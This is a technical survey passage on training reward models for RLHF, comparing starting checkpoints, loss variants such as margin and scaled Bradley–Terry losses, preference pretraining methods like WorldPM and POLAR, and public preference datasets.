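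The team also considered a reward model with 175 billion parameters. It could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made its weights less suitable for initializing the value function. A reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies, so the team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size.

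### Llama 2 and the argument from shared knowledge

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers explain that they started their reward models from chat model checkpoints so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Otherwise, they argue, a mismatch in information could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, claims that a language model has made up. For example, if the chat model names the wrong author for an obscure novel, a reward model that has not learned the right one can judge only how convincing the answer sounds.

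This is a good reason to build the reward model from the same model family as the policy, and perhaps at the same size, but a weaker reason to start from the chat version rather than the pretrained one. The researchers attribute the shared knowledge to pretraining, and their instruction tuning used only 27,540 annotated examples. A reward model that started from the pretrained Llama 2 would probably encode nearly all the same facts. The researchers report no experiment that compares the two starting points.

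To keep the reward model up to date with the policy, Meta also had annotators compare responses from recent versions of the chat model, and collected these comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The researchers did this because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses change. Fresh comparisons expose the reward model to the policy's current responses whichever checkpoint it started from, so they could provide some of the benefit that the lineage hypothesis attributes to a shared checkpoint.

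In total, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own and added about 1.5 million from public datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model can struggle when the two goals conflict:

- The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal share of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets.
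- The safety model used 90% safety data, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. The small helpfulness share improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

On Meta's helpfulness test, its helpfulness reward model chose the preferred response 63.2% of the time and its safety reward model 56.2%. On the safety test, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Both models started from chat checkpoints, so the seven-point gap on helpfulness probably comes mainly from the preference data, although the safety model also had an additional term in its loss.

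### The margin term

Llama 2's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. There were four ratings: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores this information. Meta's researchers used it by subtracting a number $m$, which depends on the rating, from the difference between the scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

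As before, $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The researchers call $m$ the margin, and it acts as a target for how far apart the scores should be. If the chosen response leads by 0.8, the gradient on the score difference is −0.31 with no margin term, −0.55 with $m = 1$, and −0.90 with $m = 3$. With a margin, training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even though their order is already right.

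With this term, the difference between two scores also no longer equals the log-odds of preference. If 69% of annotators prefer a response, the loss is now lowest at a difference of about $0.8 + m$ instead of 0.8.

In *Llama 2*, the researchers tested a small and a large version of the term on the helpfulness reward model:

| Annotators' rating | Small $m$ | Large $m$ | Accuracy without $m$ (%) | Accuracy with small $m$ (%) | Accuracy with large $m$ (%) |
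|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| **Average** | | | **62.5** | **63.0** | **62.9** |

The largest gain, 1.6 points, came on the pairs with the clearest difference, while the average rose by only half a point. The researchers held out 1,000 test pairs from each batch, so the standard error of each average is at least 0.4 points. Comparisons between the three versions are more precise because all three were tested on the same pairs. The margin term, especially the large version, also pushed scores towards two extremes. The researchers noted that this could cause problems for PPO, which is sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

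A year later, Meta dropped the margin term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its benefit diminished as the data was scaled up, but gives no figures. Data filtering may have contributed, because for Llama 3 Meta kept only the pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better", which removed most of the variation that the term encoded.

Discarding close pairs does not always help. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels the labeler was less confident in were less useful than the others, but still better to include than to leave out. They had 64,832 comparisons, however, and a team with far more data would lose less by discarding some.

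*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin automatically from the reward model's confidence, which removes the need to collect ratings from people. According to Lambert, later researchers used reward margins heavily in methods related to DPO, but most reward models don't add a margin to the standard loss.

### Llama 3 and the return to the pretrained checkpoint

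For Llama 3, Meta's researchers trained the reward model from the pretrained checkpoint. They give no reason for the change from Llama 2 and report no comparison with a reward model trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

The order of the work partly explains this. In Llama 3's later training, the team trained the reward model before instruction tuning. They sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from the latest chat model and used the reward model to select the best one. The selected responses became part of the instruction-tuning data for a new model, which the team then trained further with DPO. They also used reward scores to filter the data, counting responses in the top quarter as high quality.

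But Meta repeated this cycle six times. From the second round onwards, the team could have started each reward model from the previous round's instruction-tuned checkpoint. The order of the work therefore does not by itself explain why they kept using the pretrained checkpoint.

Llama 3's training also didn't need a value function. Meta tried PPO but found that DPO used less compute on large models and performed better, so it used the reward model mainly to choose among finished responses. Meta therefore didn't have OpenAI's practical reason for wanting a reward model whose weights could also initialize the value function.

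General English made up 82% of the comparisons in the preference data, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and languages other than English 5%. For some prompts, annotators also improved the chosen response by editing it themselves or asking the model to revise it. This produced a three-way ranking, with the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last.

To process these rankings efficiently, the researchers put the prompt and all its responses into a single sequence, with the responses in random order. This only approximates scoring each response separately, because earlier responses can affect how a model that reads from left to right represents later ones. In their tests, the shortcut made training more efficient without reducing accuracy. They describe no other experiment on the reward model's design, and this one gives no evidence about the starting checkpoint.

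### Practical reasons and measured gains

The four projects contain many measurements of reward models, but almost none of them concern the starting checkpoint:

| Project | Reward model's starting checkpoint | Reason given | Reported comparison of checkpoints | Other experiments on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 | Supervised summarizer | None | None | Amount of data, model size |
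| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | Mostly historical | "Similar results" from GPT-3 and SFT, without figures | Model size, number of passes, groups of labelers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Chat model | Shared knowledge | None | Amount of data, model size, data mixture, margin term, additional safety loss |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Pretrained model | None | None | Several responses in one sequence |

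The four projects differ in their tasks, data, model sizes and training methods, so comparing their finished policies cannot isolate the effect of the reward model's starting checkpoint. A project's success is therefore weak evidence for choosing the checkpoint it used. The projects do show that both kinds of checkpoint can work. For example, Llama 3's reward model started from a pretrained checkpoint and was good enough to select training data for a 405-billion-parameter model.

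The practical reasons for starting a reward model from the SFT checkpoint are also weaker than they first appear. A reward model used to initialize the value function must train stably, but it does not have to come from the SFT checkpoint. InstructGPT's reward model did not, and its weights still initialized the value functions for all the policies. Sharing knowledge with the policy is a reason to start both models from the same pretrained model, and convenience is a reason to use whichever checkpoint the team already has, which in 2020 was the supervised summarizer.

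Other developers also left open whether instruction tuning should come before preference training. Anthropic added a stage of preference pretraining before training on human comparisons. Controlled studies that found a clear gain from instruction tuning appeared only in 2025.

By then the convention had spread through published recipes. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) follows Stiennon and colleagues in starting a Llama-7B reward model from SFT weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a pretrained language model with a new head, but its sample code loads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on instructions and preferences. The code therefore starts from a different kind of checkpoint than the one Meta describes for its own Llama 3 reward model.

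## Anthropic's preference pretraining and its successors

Anthropic added a different stage between pretraining and training on human preferences, which it calls preference model pretraining ("preference model" is its name for a reward model). In this stage, researchers trained the model to compare texts, using millions of pairs from public websites. They then trained it on comparisons that people had made for the purpose. Like instruction tuning, the added stage is meant to produce a better starting checkpoint, so that the model needs fewer expensive human comparisons.

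### Pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the idea on language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They built their pairs from public records of what people thought of a text. On Stack Exchange, a popular answer counted as better than a less popular one to the same question. Reddit supplied comments, and Wikipedia supplied edits that someone had marked as suspected vandalism and quickly reverted, so the vandalized version was the worse text in the pair. These datasets typically had millions of pairs, while those for the final stage had thousands or tens of thousands.

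Askell and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry loss and read the score at a token that marks the end of the text. They also added a next-token loss on the better text of each pair, which improved the results. Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss on example responses, so preference pretraining on questions and answers already includes something close to instruction tuning. Some of the benefit of preference pretraining may therefore come from imitating good answers rather than from comparing them with worse ones.

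### Binary and ranked pairs

The researchers tried two versions of the data. In the ranked version, the model learns to score the better text $A$ above the worse text $B$. The binary version turns that one pair into two, each of which repeats the same text with a different label in front:

- "GOOD: A" should score above "BAD: A".
- "BAD: B" should score above "GOOD: B".

The loss for the original pair then becomes the average of two terms:

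$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{GOOD}{:}A) - r(\text{BAD}{:}A)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(\text{BAD}{:}B) - r(\text{GOOD}{:}B)\big)\Big]$$

Neither term compares a score for $A$ with a score for $B$. The model has to determine whether each text matches its label, but does not have to place all texts on a single scale.

Binary pretraining gave higher accuracy after the final stage than ranked pretraining did, even though the final reward model has to rank responses. The difference was about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs of final training data and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ranked pairs learns the particular ordering that forum users prefer, and must then unlearn it when the final data reflect different preferences. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this.

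The team also tried replacing the worse text in each Reddit pair with text written by a language model. This helped considerably on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and somewhat on OpenAI's summary comparisons, but had mixed effects on a set of ethics questions. HellaSwag and the summary data contain model-written text, while the ethics questions do not, so the reward model may have benefited from learning to recognize such text.

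### The gain by model size

To measure the benefit of preference pretraining, Askell and colleagues took models with and without it and trained them on the summary comparisons, HellaSwag and five ethics datasets. With 500 final training pairs, preference pretraining clearly improved average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

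The gain from preference pretraining shrinks as the final data grow, as the format hypothesis predicts for instruction tuning. But format probably does not explain the gain here, because forum posts and Wikipedia edits often have little in common with the final tasks. Preference pretraining may instead teach the model to use its hidden states to judge quality. It trains the reward head directly, which instruction tuning cannot do because the head does not exist yet.

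### Anthropic's three-phase recipe

Anthropic used the stage in its first large project on human feedback. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes, every reward model in the project went through three phases:

| Phase | Data | Learning rate relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Language model pretraining | Large text corpus | 1 |
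| Preference model pretraining | Comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia | 0.1 |
| Training on human feedback | Comparisons of responses in a dialogue | 0.01 |

Because the learning rate falls, each phase changes the weights more gently than the one before. Anthropic's reward models, like the one for Llama 3, learned from human comparisons without a separate instruction-tuning phase.

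Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's 2021 language models were pretrained on 400 billion tokens, a small fraction of the number used for later models, and a stronger pretrained checkpoint may benefit less from more forum text. Three later projects tried preference pretraining again with newer models.

### WorldPM and 15 million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University studied the effects of scaling up preference pretraining. They point out that the Anthropic experiments used small human datasets and tested the reward models on the same kind of data they had trained on.

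The team first trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3. On the other benchmarks, including those for safety and general conversation, it scored within two points of the model trained on the full Stack Exchange mixture, except on RM-Bench, where it led by 2.5 points. The subject of the pairs therefore seems to matter little at this stage. For instruction tuning, by contrast, the skills hypothesis predicts that gains depend on the content of the data.

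For the main runs, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. The two answers in each pair address the same question but have different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted the answer). Pairs that differed by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs that differed by more than ten. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs for a single pass, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They do not distinguish between the pretrained and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 when describing the training.

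The effect of more pairs depended on the type of test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as an answer that is well written but off the topic, the loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- On tests with a checkable answer, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The smallest model did not improve on any of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones.
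- On tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences, the loss soon stopped falling for every size, and sometimes rose.

The researchers attribute part of the last result to style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of validation pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Most of the later improvement was on the second group. As the reward model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who favour long answers. Correcting for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but scores still did not rise steadily with more data.

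More forum data helped least on subjective judgments, which limits the practical value of the method. Wang and colleagues note that developers can now check mathematics and code with programs, and that reward models remain indispensable mainly for subjective judgments.

### How much WorldPM adds to human preference data

The WorldPM team then trained reward models on three public preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without the forum stage. On the five checkable evaluations in PPE, the published scores give these averages, after a correction for style:

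| Preference data | Pairs | 7B without WorldPM | 7B with WorldPM | 72B without WorldPM | 72B with WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

At 72 billion parameters, the forum stage added 5.3 points with 7,000 preference pairs but only 1.3 with 800,000. With this stage, 7,000 human preference pairs gave a better result than 100,000 pairs without it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only about a point on each dataset, so model size mattered at least as much as the amount of preference data. The decline at 72 billion parameters may partly reflect differences among the three datasets in quality and in who labeled them.

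Not every score rose. With the largest dataset, the 72-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points on RM-Bench mathematics, and its safety results were mixed on all three datasets.

Wang and colleagues also used two 72-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy, QwQ-32B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the policy's score on their internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. On AlpacaEval, a public test in which a language model judges the responses, the score rose only from 90.9 to 91.0.

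### POLAR and recognizing which model wrote a response

WorldPM still depends on people's votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes quality judgments from the middle stage. Its method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), trains a reward model to tell whether two responses come from the same policy.

Suppose that one language model writes two answers to a prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different language model writes a third, $b_1$. The reward model reads the prompt together with two answers, a reference and a candidate. With $a_1$ as the reference, it should give $a_2$ a higher score than $b_1$:

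$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b_1)\big)$$

Developers can produce any number of such examples, because the label depends only on which model wrote the text. The researchers trained a pretrained InternLM2.5 model for one pass over this synthetic data. They then trained it on human rankings of three responses, using the best as the reference, to score the second-best above the worst.

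POLAR treats reinforcement learning as moving a policy from its starting behaviour towards a target behaviour. If a reference answer comes from the target, similarity to it can serve as the reward. However, POLAR then needs a reference answer for every prompt, both in policy training and in tests.

POLAR's benchmark results are also hard to compare with those of other reward models, because POLAR was trained with reference responses and the others were not. Dou and colleagues used the top-ranked response to each question as the reference and tested whether each reward model preferred the second-ranked response to the third. On science and engineering questions, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was right 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best competing model. The team tested the competing models both with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result.

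An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method in turn, gives a better estimate of what the POLAR stage adds. The researchers used each version of the reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct with PPO and averaged the policy's scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
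| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings with reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| POLAR stage, then human rankings with reference answers | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The policy gained 6.7 points with the larger reward model. The POLAR stage accounts for 2.4 of these, the reference answers for 1.0, and an ordinary reward model trained on the human rankings for the remaining 3.2. With the smaller reward model, the POLAR stage added 3.2 points. Training the policy directly to imitate the reference answers gave no improvement (56.44), so the references alone do not explain the result.

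The reward models without the POLAR stage were competitive on the preference tests and fell behind only when the researchers used them to train policies. The two sizes of POLAR model also scored about the same on preference tests, but training with the larger one raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average to 56.3, while training with the smaller one raised it to 52.7. A preference benchmark can therefore miss most of the benefit of a training stage, and it could miss the benefit of instruction tuning in the same way.

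The Llama result also shows that a reward model can be very useful to a policy from another family. POLAR's reward models descend from InternLM2.5, yet the larger one improved the Llama policy by 9.0 points and the InternLM3 policy by 6.7. This does not rule out an advantage from shared lineage, because Llama started from a lower average and had more room to improve.

Dou and colleagues also found that the loss in the POLAR stage falls predictably as the model grows. For models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, it was proportional to $N^{-0.0425}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 3%. That loss measures how well the reward model tells policies apart, and it may not predict how well the model judges quality after the final stage.

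### Training on web text without preference labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, building preference pairs from mathematical web pages without votes or model-written responses. They cut the pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each chunk as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the chosen response. The rejected responses are the continuations of the other chunks in the same batch.

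In a batch of $B$ chunks, each prompt $p_i$ has one true continuation $s_i$ and $B-1$ false ones, and its loss is the average over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j \neq i} -\log\sigma\big(r(p_i, s_i) - r(p_i, s_j)\big)$$

A batch of 32 therefore yields 992 comparisons, so 11 million tokens, or only about 7,000 chunks, can provide a useful amount of training. The method reduces the data needed more than the computation, because the network has to score every continuation after every prompt.

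The signal rewards a continuation for belonging to its prompt, so a wrong solution counts as chosen if it followed the problem on the web page. The gain on RewardBench 2 depended heavily on how difficult the false continuations were. When the researchers allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, many chunks in a batch came from the same document and were hard to tell apart, and the gain reached 7.7 points. When they cut only between sentences, the batches mixed unrelated passages, and the gain was 0.8 points.

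Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, the team added a small penalty on the square of each score to keep the scores near zero. In a best-of-N test on school mathematics, the reward model trained without this penalty chose worse answers as the number of responses grew, and eventually did worse than random choice.

Fan and colleagues started from four checkpoints, two of them pretrained and two instruction-tuned:

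| Starting checkpoint | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pretrained | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pretrained | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 73.8 | 57.0 |

The headline gain of 7.7 points is for Llama 3.2 3B at the best point on its learning curve, compared with the same checkpoint using a random, untrained reward head. Across five random heads, that checkpoint averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The final score of 36.2 shows that raw text contains some usable signal, but it is far below the 70s and 80s that reward models reach with ordinary preference data.

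In policy training, GRPO with the reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH test from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with a strong public reward model (41.9%). But GRPO with an untrained head on the same Qwen checkpoint reached 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the reward model had learned from the web text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.7% with the trained reward model and to 42.8% with the untrained one.

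### The missing comparison with instruction tuning

None of these projects compares its middle stage with instruction tuning under equal conditions. Each uses a control model that skipped the stage. Askell and colleagues, the WorldPM team, and Dou and colleagues trained their controls directly on the preference data, while Fan and colleagues used a control with an untrained head. These comparisons can show that an extra stage is better than none, but not that it is better than spending the same effort on instruction tuning.

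The omission is a little surprising in Anthropic's case, because Askell and colleagues describe their own method as closely related to training on many varied tasks to produce instruction-following. In one experiment, they trained some models to imitate the better response in each pair and others to score the two responses, then tested how well each kind of model picked the better one. The scoring models did much better on tasks with degrees of quality, such as summaries, and about equally well where an answer is either right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. But the researchers ranked responses by the imitation models' token probabilities and never gave those models preference training, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have worked as starting checkpoints.

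In the table of four checkpoints, the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters finished 10 points above the pretrained Llama model of the same size on RewardBench 2. Fan and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned checkpoints scored higher even before training. However, the two models come from different developers and were pretrained on different data, so the gap may have little to do with instruction tuning.

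Researchers could compare instruction tuning and preference pretraining fairly by making three copies of one pretrained checkpoint, giving one copy instruction tuning, one preference pretraining and one both, and then training all three on the same human comparisons. They would have to choose whether to match the two stages by the amount of data or by the cost of collecting it. These would be very different experiments, because WorldPM used about 30 billion tokens of forum data, while Llama 2's instruction tuning used fewer than 28,000 examples. The third copy would be the most informative, because it should need fewer human comparisons than either of the others if the two stages teach different things, but gain little from the second stage if they teach the same thing.

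## Open reward models trained on public preference datasets

Most teams that release open reward models skip the middle stage that Anthropic and later teams added. They download a finished assistant model, attach a reward head and train it directly on preference pairs. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese company Skywork AI both did this in well-known projects that focused on the preference data. NVIDIA commissioned and published new human judgments, while Skywork AI drew its pairs from existing public datasets. Nearly every model they report had already been instruction-tuned, so their experiments can show what different preference data add but not what instruction tuning adds.

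### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | About 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts with four responses each | Existing public datasets | 17 language models | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (NVIDIA) | 7,118 pairs | Mostly chats that users shared online | Language models and people | Three to five annotators per pair |
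| Skywork 80K | 81,973 pairs | Mostly Llama models | Mostly Llama 3.1 70B and 405B Instruct | Mostly another reward model |
| Tülu 3 8B preference mixture | About 270,000 pairs | Instruction-tuning data and other public sources | Tülu 3 8B SFT and other language models | GPT-4o |

HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback both have a reputation for noisy labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-7B-Chat scored below 55% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section after training on either dataset, barely better than guessing. Llama-3-70B scored no higher than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, the ratings that NVIDIA released before adding preferences.

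A broader test ranked the datasets differently. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of the popular public datasets and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks. The average was 68.8 for UltraFeedback, 68.7 for the Tülu 3 8B mixture and 63.6 for HelpSteer2. The training settings may have put HelpSteer2 at a disadvantage. If the team used its usual development settings of one pass with 256 pairs per batch, HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 pairs would have provided fewer than 30 updates.

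The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF scored lowest, at 44.8. A reward model trained on it was right only 41.9% of the time on the human preference part of PPE, which is worse than guessing. Noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, so the labels probably favor something that the benchmark's voters dislike, such as evasive answers. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset (69.4).

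### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

NVIDIA's project compared having annotators rate each response separately with having them choose between two responses. Each method suits a different training loss. Each earlier dataset had used only one of these methods, so researchers could not tell whether a difference between reward models came from the loss or from the data.

Wang and colleagues therefore collected both kinds of judgment on the same responses. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. They then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also mark both responses as invalid.

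The team kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the verdicts were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. The team then averaged the three verdicts, rounded the result and dropped pairs that came to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between annotators, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter removed the verdicts that disagreed.

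Annotators' preferences mostly matched the differences in their helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so preferences contain some information that a five-point rating loses.

### The regression loss and the scaled Bradley–Terry loss

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating itself. For a response with helpfulness rating $s$, the loss is

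$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

The regression loss needs only one response at a time, and it gives the score a fixed meaning. A response that scores 3.9 should be almost perfectly helpful, whatever the prompt. Developers can therefore discard every training example that a regression model scores below a threshold. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model gave the RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

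For the preference data, the team tested the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the margin version from Llama 2 and a new scaled version. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

A pair with $m = 3$ then counts as much as three copies of a pair with $m = 1$. The margin and scaled losses push almost equally hard when the chosen response leads by a little, but the scaled loss eases off once the lead is large:

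| Lead of the chosen response ($\Delta$) | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, margin loss ($m = 3$) | Gradient, scaled loss ($m = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.31 | −0.90 | −0.93 |
| 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

All the reward models in the comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
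| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained directly from the Instruct checkpoint differ by 0.3 points. With 2,985 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.5 points, so this difference gives no reason to prefer either method. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of each preference.

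Combining the two methods worked better than using either one alone. The team first trained the model to predict helpfulness, then continued from those weights with the scaled loss. Finally, they extrapolated by taking the change in weights between the two stages and moving 1.52 times as far in the same direction. They tried almost 30 values for this factor, so some of the 0.4-point gain from this step may come from picking the best one. The final model scored 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024. The following year, Skywork AI reported a score of 96.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

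### What preference training added to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could already judge responses before NVIDIA trained it. When prompted to say which of two responses was better, it scored 84.0 on RewardBench. Training it on NVIDIA's preference data to name the better response raised the score to 90.0, and the best version with a reward head reached 94.1.

| RewardBench section | Prompted, no further training | Trained to name the better response | Best version with a reward head |
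|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat Hard | 70.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Safety | 82.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.0 | 90.9 | 98.1 |

Preference training helped most on Chat Hard and Safety and hardly changed the Chat score, which was already high. The middle column gives the fairer estimate of the effect of preference training, because the model does the same task before and after it. The last column also reflects the change to a reward head and the additional ratings.

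Training the model to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict gave 88.1, less than training it on the verdict alone.

In early tests, NVIDIA found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was a better starting checkpoint than the pretrained Llama-3.1-70B, but it gives no scores. OpenAI had reported similar results from both kinds of checkpoint for InstructGPT. It had far more preference pairs than NVIDIA's 6,766, so the format hypothesis could explain why the findings differ. However, Meta also trained its Instruct model on preferences, so the advantage may not come from instruction tuning at all.

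NVIDIA then used its best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard, which uses a language model to judge responses to difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE. REINFORCE is simpler than PPO, and NVIDIA's version compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Because the choice of algorithm made such a large difference with the same reward model, a policy's final score is a poor guide to the reward model's quality unless the algorithm stays the same.

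### Skywork-Reward and the selection of 80,000 pairs

For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 preference pairs from a public pool of about 378,000. Around 93% of the original pool came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses.

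The team ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of each pair's two responses. ArmoRM often scored the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 higher than the 70-billion-parameter models, which the researchers considered a bias. To correct for it, they subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion-parameter model. They then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs and of the coding pairs, and the top 10% of everything else. Mathematics made up half of the remaining Magpie pairs.

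For safety, they used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and compliant answers. An early version of their reward model already handled the straightforward prompts well, so they kept only adversarial ones, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look dangerous. Training on all of these hurt the model's general judgment more than it helped safety, so they kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly. The model can still learn from these pairs because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between two scores after their order is right.

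The team trained two instruction-tuned checkpoints on the filtered pairs, on the unfiltered pool and on Preference 700K, an older mixture that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Their RewardBench scores were:

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-27B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Unfiltered pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork 80K | 92.5 | 93.8 |

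Replacing Preference 700K with the Skywork pairs added almost 6 points to both models, while switching from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a Gemma model more than three times its size added at most 1.3. Most of the gain from the Skywork pairs came from the choice of datasets, before filtering, since the unfiltered pool already accounts for about 5 of the 6 points.

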